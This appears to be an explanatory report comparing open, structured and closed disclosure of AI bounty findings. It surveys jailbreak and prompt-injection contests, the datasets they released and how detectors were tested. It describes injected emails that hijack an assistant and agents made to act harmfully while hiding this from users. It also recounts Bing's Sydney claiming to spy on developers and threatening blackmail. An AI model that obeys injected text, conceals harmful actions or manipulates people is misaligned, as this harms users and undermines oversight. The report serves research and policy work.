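# Open, structured and closed disclosure of results from AI vulnerability and harm bounties

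## AI bounties and the three ways to handle their results

An AI bounty is a programme that rewards outsiders for each valid problem they find in an AI system. The practice comes from software security, where companies have paid independent hackers for years to report holes in their products. In 2021 companies paid about $57 million in prizes through HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes, according to figures Patrick Levermore gathered in a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities. AI developers run conventional bug bounties too, but they have added another kind, in which participants try to make the system do something its developer meant to prevent. They do this by talking to the system or placing material where it will encounter it, without breaking into anything.

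For each success, the organiser receives a description of the problem, usually with the prompts and the model's outputs. The organiser can publish every submission (open disclosure), publish only what reviewers judge safe (structured disclosure) or keep the results confidential (closed disclosure). The choice is difficult because a prompt that shows researchers how a safeguard fails may also help criminals get past it.

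### What participants look for

Developers also find problems through red-teaming and audits. In red-teaming, a company pays chosen experts to attack its system, as OpenAI did before it released GPT-4. In an audit, it contracts an outside organisation to test for misuse or misbehaviour. A bounty is open to the public, or at least to people who have proved themselves in earlier contests, and it pays for findings rather than time. Most participants therefore earn nothing. Fewer than 1% of HackerOne accounts have ever won a cash prize. Levermore expected red-teamers and auditors, who have contracts and personal connections with the developer, to keep quiet about their findings more often than participants in an open contest, whose ties to the company are looser.

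Some organisers now run both public and private testing. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a public competition with $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan, the security start-up that runs it, also operates private arenas for AI developers, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) that forbid them to reveal what they find.

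The broadest term for what AI bounty participants look for is "flaw". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a stated or implied policy on an AI system's safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before anyone is harmed. Once it causes harm, the event is called an "incident". Flaws include algorithmic bias, for which Twitter ran a bounty in 2021, and classic security holes, which earn the highest rewards. OpenAI offers up to $30,000 for a critical hole in a core product such as ChatGPT and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, or up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

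A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many are trivial and yield a rude remark or a fact that any search engine would supply. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing the leading companies' models, Davies compares it to a recipe that repeatedly gives harmful and accurate information, as opposed to a model that once said something toxic. Breadth is one of four axes on Anthropic's draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, and a technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth.

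Bounty organisers need a way to grade whether a jailbreak is universal. In one programme with 183 active participants, Anthropic provided ten forbidden queries and a model protected by a prototype filter against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons knowledge. Anthropic accepted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten queries in detail.

Companies accept reports of some AI flaws more readily than others. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. It found that 36% had no channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among those that did, 91% put breaches of ordinary security goals in scope, 45% harmful output, 27% jailbreaks and 17% hallucination (a model's invention of false information).

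Those percentages cover public policies, but the most serious jailbreaks are mostly reported through private programmes. Anthropic ran an early invitation-only bounty that paid up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in fields such as CBRN. Since July 2026, OpenAI has offered $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety challenge, in a private programme that requires an application and an NDA. There are exceptions, such as a HackerOne channel that Anthropic opened for cyber jailbreaks in its Claude Fable 5 model, but companies that pay well for dangerous jailbreaks generally decide in advance that few people will see them.

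### One submission, from discovery to payment

The organiser of a bounty first sets a budget and a scope, which defines the systems participants may test and the problems that count. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty whose scope includes attacks on AI agents, which browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. A participant might discover that text from an outsider can hijack such an agent and make it leak its user's private data. OpenAI accepts such a finding if the attack works at least half the time.

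The participant writes up what happened, how serious it is and the steps that reproduce it. A reliable proof of concept helps engineers isolate the fault and see when an attacker could exploit it, which is why OpenAI pays more for good reports in its security programme, as Pogorelec notes. The reports most useful to engineers would therefore also be the most useful to anyone who stole them.

Staff then triage the submission by checking that it is in scope, trying to reproduce the behaviour and judging how serious it is. At OpenAI, a safety team and a security team share this work and may pass a report from one programme to the other. Too many submissions can slow triage. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub, which hosts software code, divided its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July 2026. An organiser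 that can barely keep up with its submissions will also struggle to review them for publication.

If the finding is valid, the company pays the finder. The Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500 for agent flaws, according to Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT. Other people also have a stake in the finding, so someone has to decide which of them will see it. The agent's users may want to know that their data was at risk. A rival developer may sell an agent with the same weakness, and researchers who build defences could use the example.

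If the participant has signed an NDA, the contract already settles most of how the results can be disclosed. Otherwise, the parties decide case by case. In its bug bounty terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they discover, but asks them to agree the timing with the company and tell nobody until they have its written confirmation. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. But they found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

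### Open, structured and closed disclosure

Levermore set the three options side by side, with their advantages and drawbacks:

| Model | What the organiser does | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Publishes all submissions | Publicises the examples and the contest; makes AI risks better known | May hand malicious users examples of how to exploit AI systems |
| Structured | Publishes after a review, and removes, delays or restricts hazardous details | Keeps the benefits of transparency at a lower risk | Takes more time and effort; gives companies a convenient excuse to withhold submissions |
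| Closed | Keeps submissions and findings confidential | Carries the least risk of a harmful leak | Leaves safety researchers and the public with fewer examples |

Levermore wrote between January and June 2023, when only Twitter and OpenAI had run bounties for AI harms. OpenAI's was the ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022, which drew 1,500 entries and gave 20 prizes of $500 each in credits for using OpenAI's models. OpenAI had not released the entries when Levermore finished the report. One researcher felt that OpenAI's researchers had learned nothing valuable from them, and mostly blamed the way the company had set up the contest. With so little evidence available, the report bases its comparison on interviews and the analogy with software. Its list of considerations is sound, but it doesn't estimate their size, such as how much a malicious user gains from a published prompt or how much research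 is prevented by keeping one confidential.

The middle row, structured disclosure, also includes very different practices. One organiser might publish everything except one dangerous prompt, while another might release a two-page summary and show the rest to a few approved laboratories. For a reader who wants to know what went wrong with a model, the second may be hardly better than publishing nothing.

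The term "coordinated disclosure" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. When recommending particular programmes, Levermore uses it to mean that the organiser publishes by default whatever it deems safe. In the older software security meaning, the finder tells the maker first, and the public learns of the problem after a fix or an agreed period. A structured release, by contrast, may withhold some details permanently.

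### How software security came to coordinated disclosure

Someone who finds a software vulnerability can report it privately to the vendor, who may do nothing, or publish it immediately, which warns users but also helps attackers before a fix exists. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has taken reports from finders, passed them to the affected vendors and published advisories.

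In its early years the centre published fairly sparingly, and many people who found vulnerabilities published without it. CERT/CC (2000) explained that researchers, programmers and system administrators who discover a vulnerability "often feel they have no choice" but to go public to try to force the vendor to act. Their publications often included working exploits, and frequently came out before the vendor had a fair chance to provide a fix.

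From 9 October 2000 the centre's policy was therefore to publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch ready. It could shorten the period if attackers were already exploiting the vulnerability, or extend it if the repair meant changing an industry standard or the core of an operating system. It would tell vendors its plans beforehand, let them put their disagreement on record, and credit the finder. The centre would disclose the existence and nature of a problem but would not distribute exploits, because in its experience malicious users harm more people with exploits than the few who benefit from having them.

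Route Fifty (2000) reported the change amid a "simmering controversy over full disclosure", which the compromise did not end. One critic, Paller, told Government Technology that waiting 45 days for a vendor's fix helped attackers, since "the bad guys don't need 45 days", but conceded that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both camps. The other camp worried that publishing a vulnerability without a patch would leave users exposed.

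According to CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide*, most vendors and researchers in traditional computing now accept that the vendor gets some time to repair a vulnerability before wider publication. During this period, called an embargo, the finder agrees not to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that embargoes customarily last a few months and that finders could still warn other affected parties privately during that time. Because the embargo has an end date, a vendor can ask for more time but cannot bury the finding simply by failing to act.

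CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* describes coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) as gathering information from finders, coordinating how it is shared among the people concerned, and disclosing both the vulnerability and its mitigations. In practice, the coordinator keeps asking who else should know until the answer is "no one".

### Where AI flaws differ

An embargo makes most sense when a repair will follow. Software vendors can often patch faulty code, but a model's behaviour comes from training and seldom from a line that an engineer can rewrite. OpenAI left model safety issues out of its original bug bounty, explaining that they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). Levermore likewise expected many AI issues to wait for a future version of the model, though Barton-Cooper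 and Gleave hold that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. When no repair is in sight, the deadline makes much less sense, because publication on day 45 would expose a weakness that still works, while an embargo that lasts until the fix might never end.

The other difference is that one attack may work on several companies' models. Ordinary software also has shared weaknesses, and CERT/CC exists partly to deal with them, but the coordinator can usually find out which products contain the faulty component. With AI that may be impossible. CERT/CC once handled a weakness in all classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker could make any of them misclassify inputs. CERT/CC had no vendor to contact, because the inventors of the method had not deployed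 the vulnerable products and nobody had a list of the companies that had.

Longpre and colleagues use "universal flaw" for a flaw that affects many AI systems at once. Such a flaw may concern only one narrow behaviour that the systems share, whereas a universal jailbreak opens many kinds of forbidden request, perhaps in a single model. An attack with both properties is the hardest case for any disclosure rule because it works for many kinds of forbidden request on many systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that would route each report to every developer and agency concerned. At present, recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to write to each company separately. The makers of rival chatbots are known, so the finder can at least list them, but a company left out may learn of the attack only on the day of publication, along with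 the people who would use it.

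## Open disclosure: publishing submissions and what researchers do with them

An organiser that publishes every submission doesn't have to decide whom to warn, because everyone gets the data at the same time. But before the first entry arrives, it has to settle questions such as whether participants consent to publication and what others may do with their text. Most open programmes so far have been contests, which pay for the best entries rather than every valid one. The largest have concerned prompt injection, in which text from a user or an outside source overrides the instructions an application gave its model.

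### Terms, licence and format

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject is unusually well documented. Between December 2024 and April 2025, participants wrote emails to make a simulated email assistant send a message that its user had not requested. The paper *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the rules that everyone accepted on signing up. Participants kept ownership of their entries but gave Microsoft an irrevocable right to use them for any purpose, including commercial ones, and to put them in a public dataset without asking again. They could expect no payment or credit beyond what the rules offered. Microsoft also disclaimed responsibility for what visitors to a public website did with an entry.

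Microsoft released the data under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. Some later uses required the right to redistribute. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, merged twenty public datasets of prompt injections into one collection, and accepted only MIT-licensed datasets so that they could redistribute the result. This rule would have excluded data from a contest with stricter terms, regardless of the quality of its attacks.

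Each LLMail-Inject record contains the email's subject and body, the level under attack, a timestamp and flags showing how far the attack got. Team numbers replace participants' names, so readers can follow a team's attempts without identifying its members. The release also includes the harmless emails that surrounded each attack, the model's instructions and the code of the contest platform. Microsoft withheld one component, a text classifier it uses in production to detect injections, but published the classifier's result for every submission. Other researchers can therefore recompute the contest's results, but they can't test a new attack against the full set of defences.

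The organisers avoided much of the redaction by choosing harmless goals. On most levels of LLMail-Inject, success meant sending a one-word email. In the 2023 contest HackAPrompt, participants mostly tried to make a model print a set phrase. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* that they chose this goal because a computer could check it automatically and because they wanted to avoid generating truly harmful content. The techniques may still help someone with worse aims, but the organisers had no weapons instructions to remove. This approach would hardly work for a CBRN bounty that, like Anthropic's, accepts a jailbreak only when the model has answered the forbidden queries in detail.

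### Twitter's image-cropping contest

Twitter ran the first public bounty for algorithmic bias in 2021. It covered a program that cropped pictures for previews by estimating what a viewer would want to see first. Twitter had already dropped the program after users found that it chose white faces over Black ones, as The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) recounts. From 30 July to 6 August, anyone could study the code and submit an assessment of its biases. Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who headed Twitter's machine learning ethics team, and Jutta Williams, a product lead on the team, organised the bounty, and that there were five cash prizes of between $500 and $3,500. The winners received $7,000 in all.

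Users had earlier tested the cropping by posting their own pictures and looking at the previews. Publishing the code let contest participants run the program directly, on as many pictures as they liked. The third-placed entry used memes in two languages to show that the program favoured Latin script over Arabic, as 9to5Mac reported. The prize for the most innovative entry went to a participant who found that the program preferred emojis with lighter skin, and the prize for the most generalisable entry went to the discovery that padding around a picture could prevent the cropping. Hi-Network reports that other submissions concerned veterans, religious groups, elderly and disabled people, and users of non-Western languages. The organisers concluded that the biases seemed to be embedded in the core of the model.

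Twitter linked to the code of each winning entry on GitHub, according to 9to5Mac. Researchers can therefore rerun a handful of entries, such as the emoji test, but the rest reached most readers only as a list of affected groups. The list doesn't include the number of pictures behind the finding about disabled people, or the number of participants who looked for a bias and found none. Twitter's contest was therefore open about the algorithm but only partly open about the results. Twitter later wrote, in a post reprinted by Machine Learning Times, that the findings had confirmed that it could not solve such problems alone.

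### The large attack contests

HackAPrompt drew more than 2,800 participants from over 50 countries and offered prizes worth $37,500. It had ten challenges, each built around an ordinary task such as translation or writing a story. Participants wrote text that went into a template with the developer's instructions, and had to make one of three models ignore those instructions. They could experiment in an online playground before submitting their best prompts for scoring. They solved nine challenges within a few days but never solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

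The organisers released both the playground attempts and the scored submissions. In the playground set, 43,295 of 560,161 prompts succeeded (7.7%), compared with 34,641 of 41,596 in the submissions set (83.2%). Most playground attempts failed, and participants submitted prompts that had already worked. Someone who saw only the submissions could therefore overestimate how often attacks on these models succeed.

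A smaller contest followed in 2024 at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. Teams built defences around a secret, then tried to extract other teams' secrets. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) accompanied the release of more than 137,000 conversations. Each may have many turns, so researchers can study how an attacker changes tactics after a refusal.

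LLMail-Inject extended the idea of a contest between attackers and defenders over two phases. The first drew 621 participants and 370,724 submissions. Microsoft then strengthened its defences based on the attacks that had got through, and the second phase added 218 participants and 90,916 submissions. To succeed, an attack had to reach the model, escape detection and make the assistant send the right text to the right address. Participants knew which defences they faced and received feedback on each stage, but did not see the model's reply or its full instructions. Microsoft released all 461,640 submissions.

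OpenAI left more of the publishing to participants. In August 2025 it opened a contest with a $500,000 prize fund for finding flaws in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model (anyone can download its trained parameters and run it). According to *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025), a copy of the contest's rules, each team could submit up to five findings with prompts, outputs and the means to reproduce them. Teams kept the files private until the deadline. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere scored the findings for severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and method. Teams could also earn marks for reusable code. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) gives a total of over 5,900 participants, though only a little more than 600 entries came in.

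In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI promised a report and an open evaluation dataset "based on validated findings". The dataset would therefore contain only the findings that judges accepted, not every submission. It is unclear whether OpenAI has released either. Some teams published their own work. An account by the entrant ndurner, *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, links to a project that included code for repeating its analysis. The project's finding also worked on OpenAI's o4-mini. Holistic AI, one of the ten winners, posted its write-up on Kaggle, the platform that hosted the contest. Team Unit420 (2025) put its work in the public domain, with material for reproducing 43 vulnerabilities, of which it had selected five to enter. The public record therefore depends on which teams chose to publish, and it includes findings that were never entered in the contest.

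Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, described a related problem at the start of the contest. OpenAI asked for new vulnerabilities without making clear which ones it already knew about or what it had done about them. A public archive of earlier submissions would help participants judge whether a finding was new. Weedon also asked whether findings lead to real changes or only to documentation. To answer that, OpenAI would have to publish its own decisions as well.

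The main comparable release from 2026 is much narrower than LLMail-Inject. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a contest on Gray Swan's platform in which 464 participants attacked agents built on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user in its final reply. The organisers published their testing software, but only 95 of the 8,648 successful attacks. All 95 worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, and failed on every closed model. The AI companies involved received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and the British and American government AI institutes received everything.

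| Contest | Participants | Material collected | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | More than 2,800 | About 602,000 prompts | Playground attempts and scored entries |
| LLMail-Inject | 839 | 461,640 emails | Every submission, but not one of the classifiers |
| gpt-oss-20b | More than 5,900 | More than 600 entries | Write-ups and code from individual teams; OpenAI also promised a dataset of validated findings |
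| Gray Swan's indirect injection contest | 464 | 271,588 attempts | Testing software and 95 attacks |

Even contests that collect attacks on this scale don't usually release all of them. Abdelnabi and colleagues point to one with 1.8 million attempts that released no attack data, and to another whose organisers published only a subset that they described as lower quality. Such subsets provide useful examples but represent the full set of attacks poorly. For instance, researchers can't use the 95 attacks on Qwen to estimate how often attacks carry over from one model to another, because the organisers chose only attacks that didn't.

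### Counting failures and checking the judges

When every submission is published, researchers can see at which stage attacks fail. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, about 180,000 emails reached the model without setting off a detector. The assistant tried to send a message in only 7,200 of these cases, and it got both the address and the text right in about 3,000, less than 1% of all submissions. Among the 183,000 emails that the defences detected, it tried to send a message in 34,000 cases. Detected attacks therefore got the assistant to try to send a message more than four times as often as undetected ones. Attackers apparently had to weaken their instructions to disguise them. A list of successful attacks would not have shown this, because it would have left out the strong attacks that the detectors caught.

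The team numbers and failed attempts also give some idea of how much effort it takes to beat each defence. Teams that eventually beat the text classifier needed 89 submissions on average before their first success. The average was 159 for TaskTracker, which looks for signs in the model's internal activity that it has drifted from its task, and 506 for a second language model acting as judge. The counts vary enormously between teams, and the averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they probably understate the difficulty. But they show which defences a patient attacker can beat quickly and which take much longer, which a simple count of successes can't do.

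Raw success rates can also mislead because contestants favour the models that offer the largest rewards. HackAPrompt doubled the score for attacks on ChatGPT and offered a separate $2,000 prize for FlanT5-XXL, an open model from Google. The playground set contains 276,506 prompts against ChatGPT and 227,801 against FlanT5-XXL, but only 55,854 against GPT-3, although GPT-3 was the default. These counts reflect the organisers' incentives at least as much as contestants' interest in the models. Readers can allow for this because the organisers published the scoring rules.

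The wording of the task matters too. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 automated attacks in which they kept the attacking model fixed and varied its instructions. Instructions that gave examples of harm were associated with higher success rates, and those that defined the harm explicitly with lower ones. Some organisers of the exercises they reviewed had published their instructions in full, some had withheld them to prevent misuse, and others had not described them at all. Feffer and colleagues conclude that results without the instructions behind them are "uninterpretable", which is fair for success rates but too strong for a single attack that anyone can try again.

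Complete records also let outsiders check how the organisers decided what counted as an attack. Abdelnabi and colleagues used a language model to label about 130,000 prompts, then checked 200 labels by hand and found 198 correct. Readers can download the data and check a different 200. In the Gray Swan contest, a language model scored most of the agents' replies from 0 to 10, and an attack passed only if every score was above 7. Dziemian and colleagues based this threshold on earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. Outsiders can inspect the scoring software, but with only 95 attacks to examine, they can't work out how many of the 8,648 successes would survive a stricter threshold.

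### Reuse on newer models and in new defences

The clearest benefit of publishing prompts in full is that researchers can run them on models built after the prompts were written. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed LLMail-Inject attacks without adapting them. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. On Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the rate was 32%, compared with less than 5% on earlier benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly fill a few fixed templates with different requests, whereas many of the contest emails read like ordinary messages from a colleague.

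The replay counted any unauthorised use of the email tool as a success. The contest had also required attacks to send the right text to the right address and evade detection, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable. The comparison with older benchmarks suggests that SecAlign had learnt to resist familiar kinds of injection better than injections in general. Its developers could not have discovered this from a benchmark full of familiar kinds.

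The attacks also worked on other tasks. The same emails made a simple coding agent built on GPT-4o misbehave 37% of the time. In a later revision of the paper, the researchers used a language model to sort the successful second-phase attacks into 12 families, then had it write 500 new prompts based on those families. Ninety of the prompts worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten worked on GPT-5.2. Both attackers and people testing a new product could generate new examples this way.

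Other groups have used the data to find gaps in their own benchmarks. Damianakis and Psounis combined LLMail-Inject and the SaTML data with eighteen other datasets and removed exact copies, which left 444,498 distinct attacks. They classified thousands of these by how the text subverts the model. People who could adapt to a defence, as LLMail-Inject participants did, favoured methods that standard benchmarks underrepresent, so a developer who tests only on those benchmarks will neglect some of the methods that motivated people prefer. The contests' published summaries could not have supported this comparison, because each set of organisers labelled its attacks differently.

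Developers of detectors, the programs that screen text before a model acts on it, have made particular use of contest data. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) trained classifiers on HackAPrompt's playground set, but first replaced the contest's target phrase with random strings, because a classifier could otherwise have scored well by looking for the phrase. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) used 272 attacks from LLMail-Inject. The contest supplied only attacks, so the researchers created 272 harmless emails by having a language model rewrite each one without its injection.

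A contest can provide a common test even if it keeps most of its attacks private. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI reused the scenarios from the Gray Swan contest to compare an automated attacker with human participants. OpenAI had helped design the contest, but others can use the published software to test their own attacks on the same scenarios. However, they can't reproduce the human participants' results without the original attacks.

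### Duplicates, stale attacks and overfitted defences

These datasets contain less variety than their size suggests. LLMail-Inject's 461,640 submissions include only 208,095 distinct prompts, because participants often tried the same email on several levels. Many of the distinct prompts are small variations on one another. If a researcher splits them at random into a training set and a test set, nearly identical attacks will end up in both, and a detector will seem to recognise new attacks when it was trained on almost the same ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting the data by team and phase, which is possible only because they released the team numbers.

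Some entries are not attacks. Participants also sent ordinary emails to see how the defences would react, and the labelling model classified 9,452 first-phase prompts as containing no injection and another 23,911 as unclear. Only about 29,000 prompts across both phases made the assistant use its email tool, and about 3,000 of those also evaded the defences. Researchers who want difficult tests can use those 3,000, which make up less than 2% of the distinct prompts. The failed attempts are still useful because they provide the counts described above, but a developer who treats all of the hundreds of thousands of submissions as useful attacks will greatly overestimate how many there are.

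The lack of harmless examples is a more serious gap for anyone choosing a defence, because attack data alone can't show how often a detector flags legitimate emails. In the replays, a combination of detectors caught 99.8% of the attacks that had triggered the email tool. But when Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a similar combination, with the contest's settings, on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron, it flagged 10% of them. Few offices would accept an assistant that refused to handle that many.

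It is harder to judge how long published attacks stay useful. Dziemian and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks carry outdated attacks aimed at models that are becoming irrelevant, and plan to update theirs every quarter. The LLMail-Inject replays suggest that well-written attacks last longer than this implies, since many still worked on models released after the contest. However, the results varied widely between models, all of which have since been superseded. When an old attack fails on a new model, the model may be more robust in general, or its developers may only have trained it on that attack. With gpt-oss-20b, by contrast, anyone who saved the model's weights can test a published finding on exactly the system that the participant attacked, even years later.

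Once attacks are public, developers can also build defences that recognise those attacks and little else. LLMail-Inject's organisers deliberately did something similar in the second phase, adding a blocklist that rejected first-phase attacks and close paraphrases, which forced participants to find new approaches. Nobody beat the combined defences on the stronger of the two models, GPT-4o-mini, but the organisers had changed several other defences at the same time, so it's unclear how much the blocklist contributed. The updated text classifier caught 67.8% of the first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool, but only 48.7% of the second-phase ones.

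*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found the same weakness on a wider scale when it tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text that agents process. It concluded that benchmark scores mostly measure how closely the test resembles a detector's training data, and that nobody checks whether the two overlap. Open data makes overlap more likely, but it also lets others check for overlap if the detector's developer publishes the training data too. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) runs a fairer test by training a detector on the first of LLMail-Inject's two phases and testing it on the second.

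No fixed collection of attacks can replace an attacker who responds to the defence, though. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks, using an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A published dataset can therefore show with little effort that a defence is bad, but a good score on it is weak evidence that the defence will hold. The only defence that held in these tests was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked the model's answers before the user saw them and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

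## What public examples do for policy and public understanding

Legislators are more likely to read a newspaper article about one alarming chatbot conversation than to open a dataset of prompt injections. Levermore's report for Rethink Priorities counts such demonstrations of failure among the benefits of bounties because they could help convince policymakers to take AI risks seriously. The argument is that people respond more readily to a concrete failure that someone can check than to an expert's abstract warning.

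For a published example to lead to change, people have to notice it, understand what went wrong and believe that the fault lies with the system rather than with whoever prompted it. Someone with the power to change something then has to act. Publishing the results is only the first step, and the evidence that examples attract attention is much stronger than the evidence that they change laws.

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour by AI systems, designed a bounty to produce examples for the public. From 5 August to 9 September 2025 it collected cases of AI agents pursuing goals that their users had not intended. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) lists eight criteria for judging the entries, including a threat that non-experts can easily grasp, a scenario that fits into two or three sentences, and "viral potential". Palisade received 295 submissions,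 awarded nine of them prizes of $250 to $1,000, and put the dataset online.

Criteria like these favour striking cases, so the winning entries don't show how often agents misbehave. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that participants could refine an entry until it met the criteria, and that this differs from finding misbehaviour nobody was looking for. They did not test whether small changes to the prompts would make the behaviour disappear.

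### The Sydney conversations

Advocates of publication most often cite the case of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which did not come from a bounty. Microsoft added the chatbot, internally code-named Sydney, to its search engine on 7 February 2023, and users and journalists soon began to publish their conversations with it. On 14 February it told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Fortune (2023) reported that the two-hour chat left Roose "deeply unsettled". In other conversations the chatbot claimed to have spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams and threatened to blackmail a professor.

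Akash Wasil, whom Levermore consulted, argued that publishing Sydney's failures did very little harm and interested policymakers, who invited AI safety researchers to discuss longer-term problems. Levermore therefore worried that confidential bounties could do harm by paying people to report privately failures they would otherwise have made public.

Wasil's judgement about harm is plausible, since a chatbot's declaration of love is of no use to a criminal. A jailbreak that extracts weapons information could be useful to one, so we can infer little from this example about the harm from publishing such a jailbreak.

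A letter from Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado is independent evidence of the policymakers' interest. On 21 March, five weeks after Roose's conversation, he wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Snap, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Bennet (2023) cited all three Bing conversations, along with failures of other chatbots. For instance, Snapchat's chatbot had given researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl suggestions for lying to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. Bennet asked the companies whether they had assessed the risks to young users before release, how they audited their models, whether the public could see the audits, and how many staff worked on safe deployment. Nextgov's *‘Alarming Content’ from AI Chatbots Raises Child Safety Concerns, Senator Says* (2023) also linked the letter to news reports about disturbing chatbot output.

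Almost seven months after Roose's conversation with Microsoft's chatbot, Senator Josh Hawley consulted Roose's article while questioning Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, at a Senate hearing on 12 September (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). Hawley wanted Microsoft to raise the chatbot's minimum age from 13. Smith replied that Roose had spent two hours "trying to break the system" when only 20,000 people had access, and that Microsoft had fixed the problem by the next day. Hawley asked whether Microsoft had foreseen everything a 13-year-old might ask. Smith offered to discuss the right age further but made no commitment. The exchange brought the episode back into the news, and KUOW's *‘I don’t want 13 year olds to be your guinea pig.’* retold it for a general audience.

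These records support Wasil's point about policymakers' interest, but Bennet and Hawley used the conversations to argue about children, while Wasil meant longer-term risks. Sydney may not have been decisive for Bennet, since the Snapchat examples fitted the letter's subject better and had appeared less than two weeks before it. According to Smith, the quickest response to Roose's article came from Microsoft.

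Smith's reply to Hawley is also the obvious way to dismiss a bounty submission, since every participant is trying to break the system. It has some merit if the question is what ordinary users will encounter, but much less if the concern is deliberate misuse, because criminals will try to break the system too.

### How incident databases help

Bennet's footnotes cite newspapers, magazines and a Twitter post, which someone had to find individually. An incident database collects such sources in advance, with an entry for each event that includes a description and links to the original reports. A campaigner or a legislator's staff can then cite the entry, look for similar cases and show that a failure has happened more than once. Levermore says the AI Incident Database raises awareness and helps drive regulation, but doesn't identify a rule it influenced.

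Collected incidents can also help researchers study what the public understands. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) started from an earlier classification of failures derived from publicly reported incidents. They wrote 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot, covering 12 kinds of failure, and surveyed 960 people in the United States, each assigned a scenario at random. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a model's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin with a developer's decisions, such as problematic ways of collecting data. A screenshot of a bad answer will therefore probably make sense to more people than an equally serious finding about how a company built its model.

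A database of reported incidents can't show how common a failure is, because it depends on what people notice and choose to report. A rise in entries may mean more failures or more journalists looking for them. If a database accepts only events that caused harm, many bounty findings would not qualify. Findings that an organiser keeps confidential can't enter a public database.

### Evidence from surveys and experiments

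A good test of the claim would show a real AI failure to some randomly chosen people and an abstract warning to others, then compare their views on regulation. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the closest thing to this, a pair of focus-group studies from the summer of 2026. Engagious, a message-testing firm, tested a script in favour of AI safety rules on conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part.

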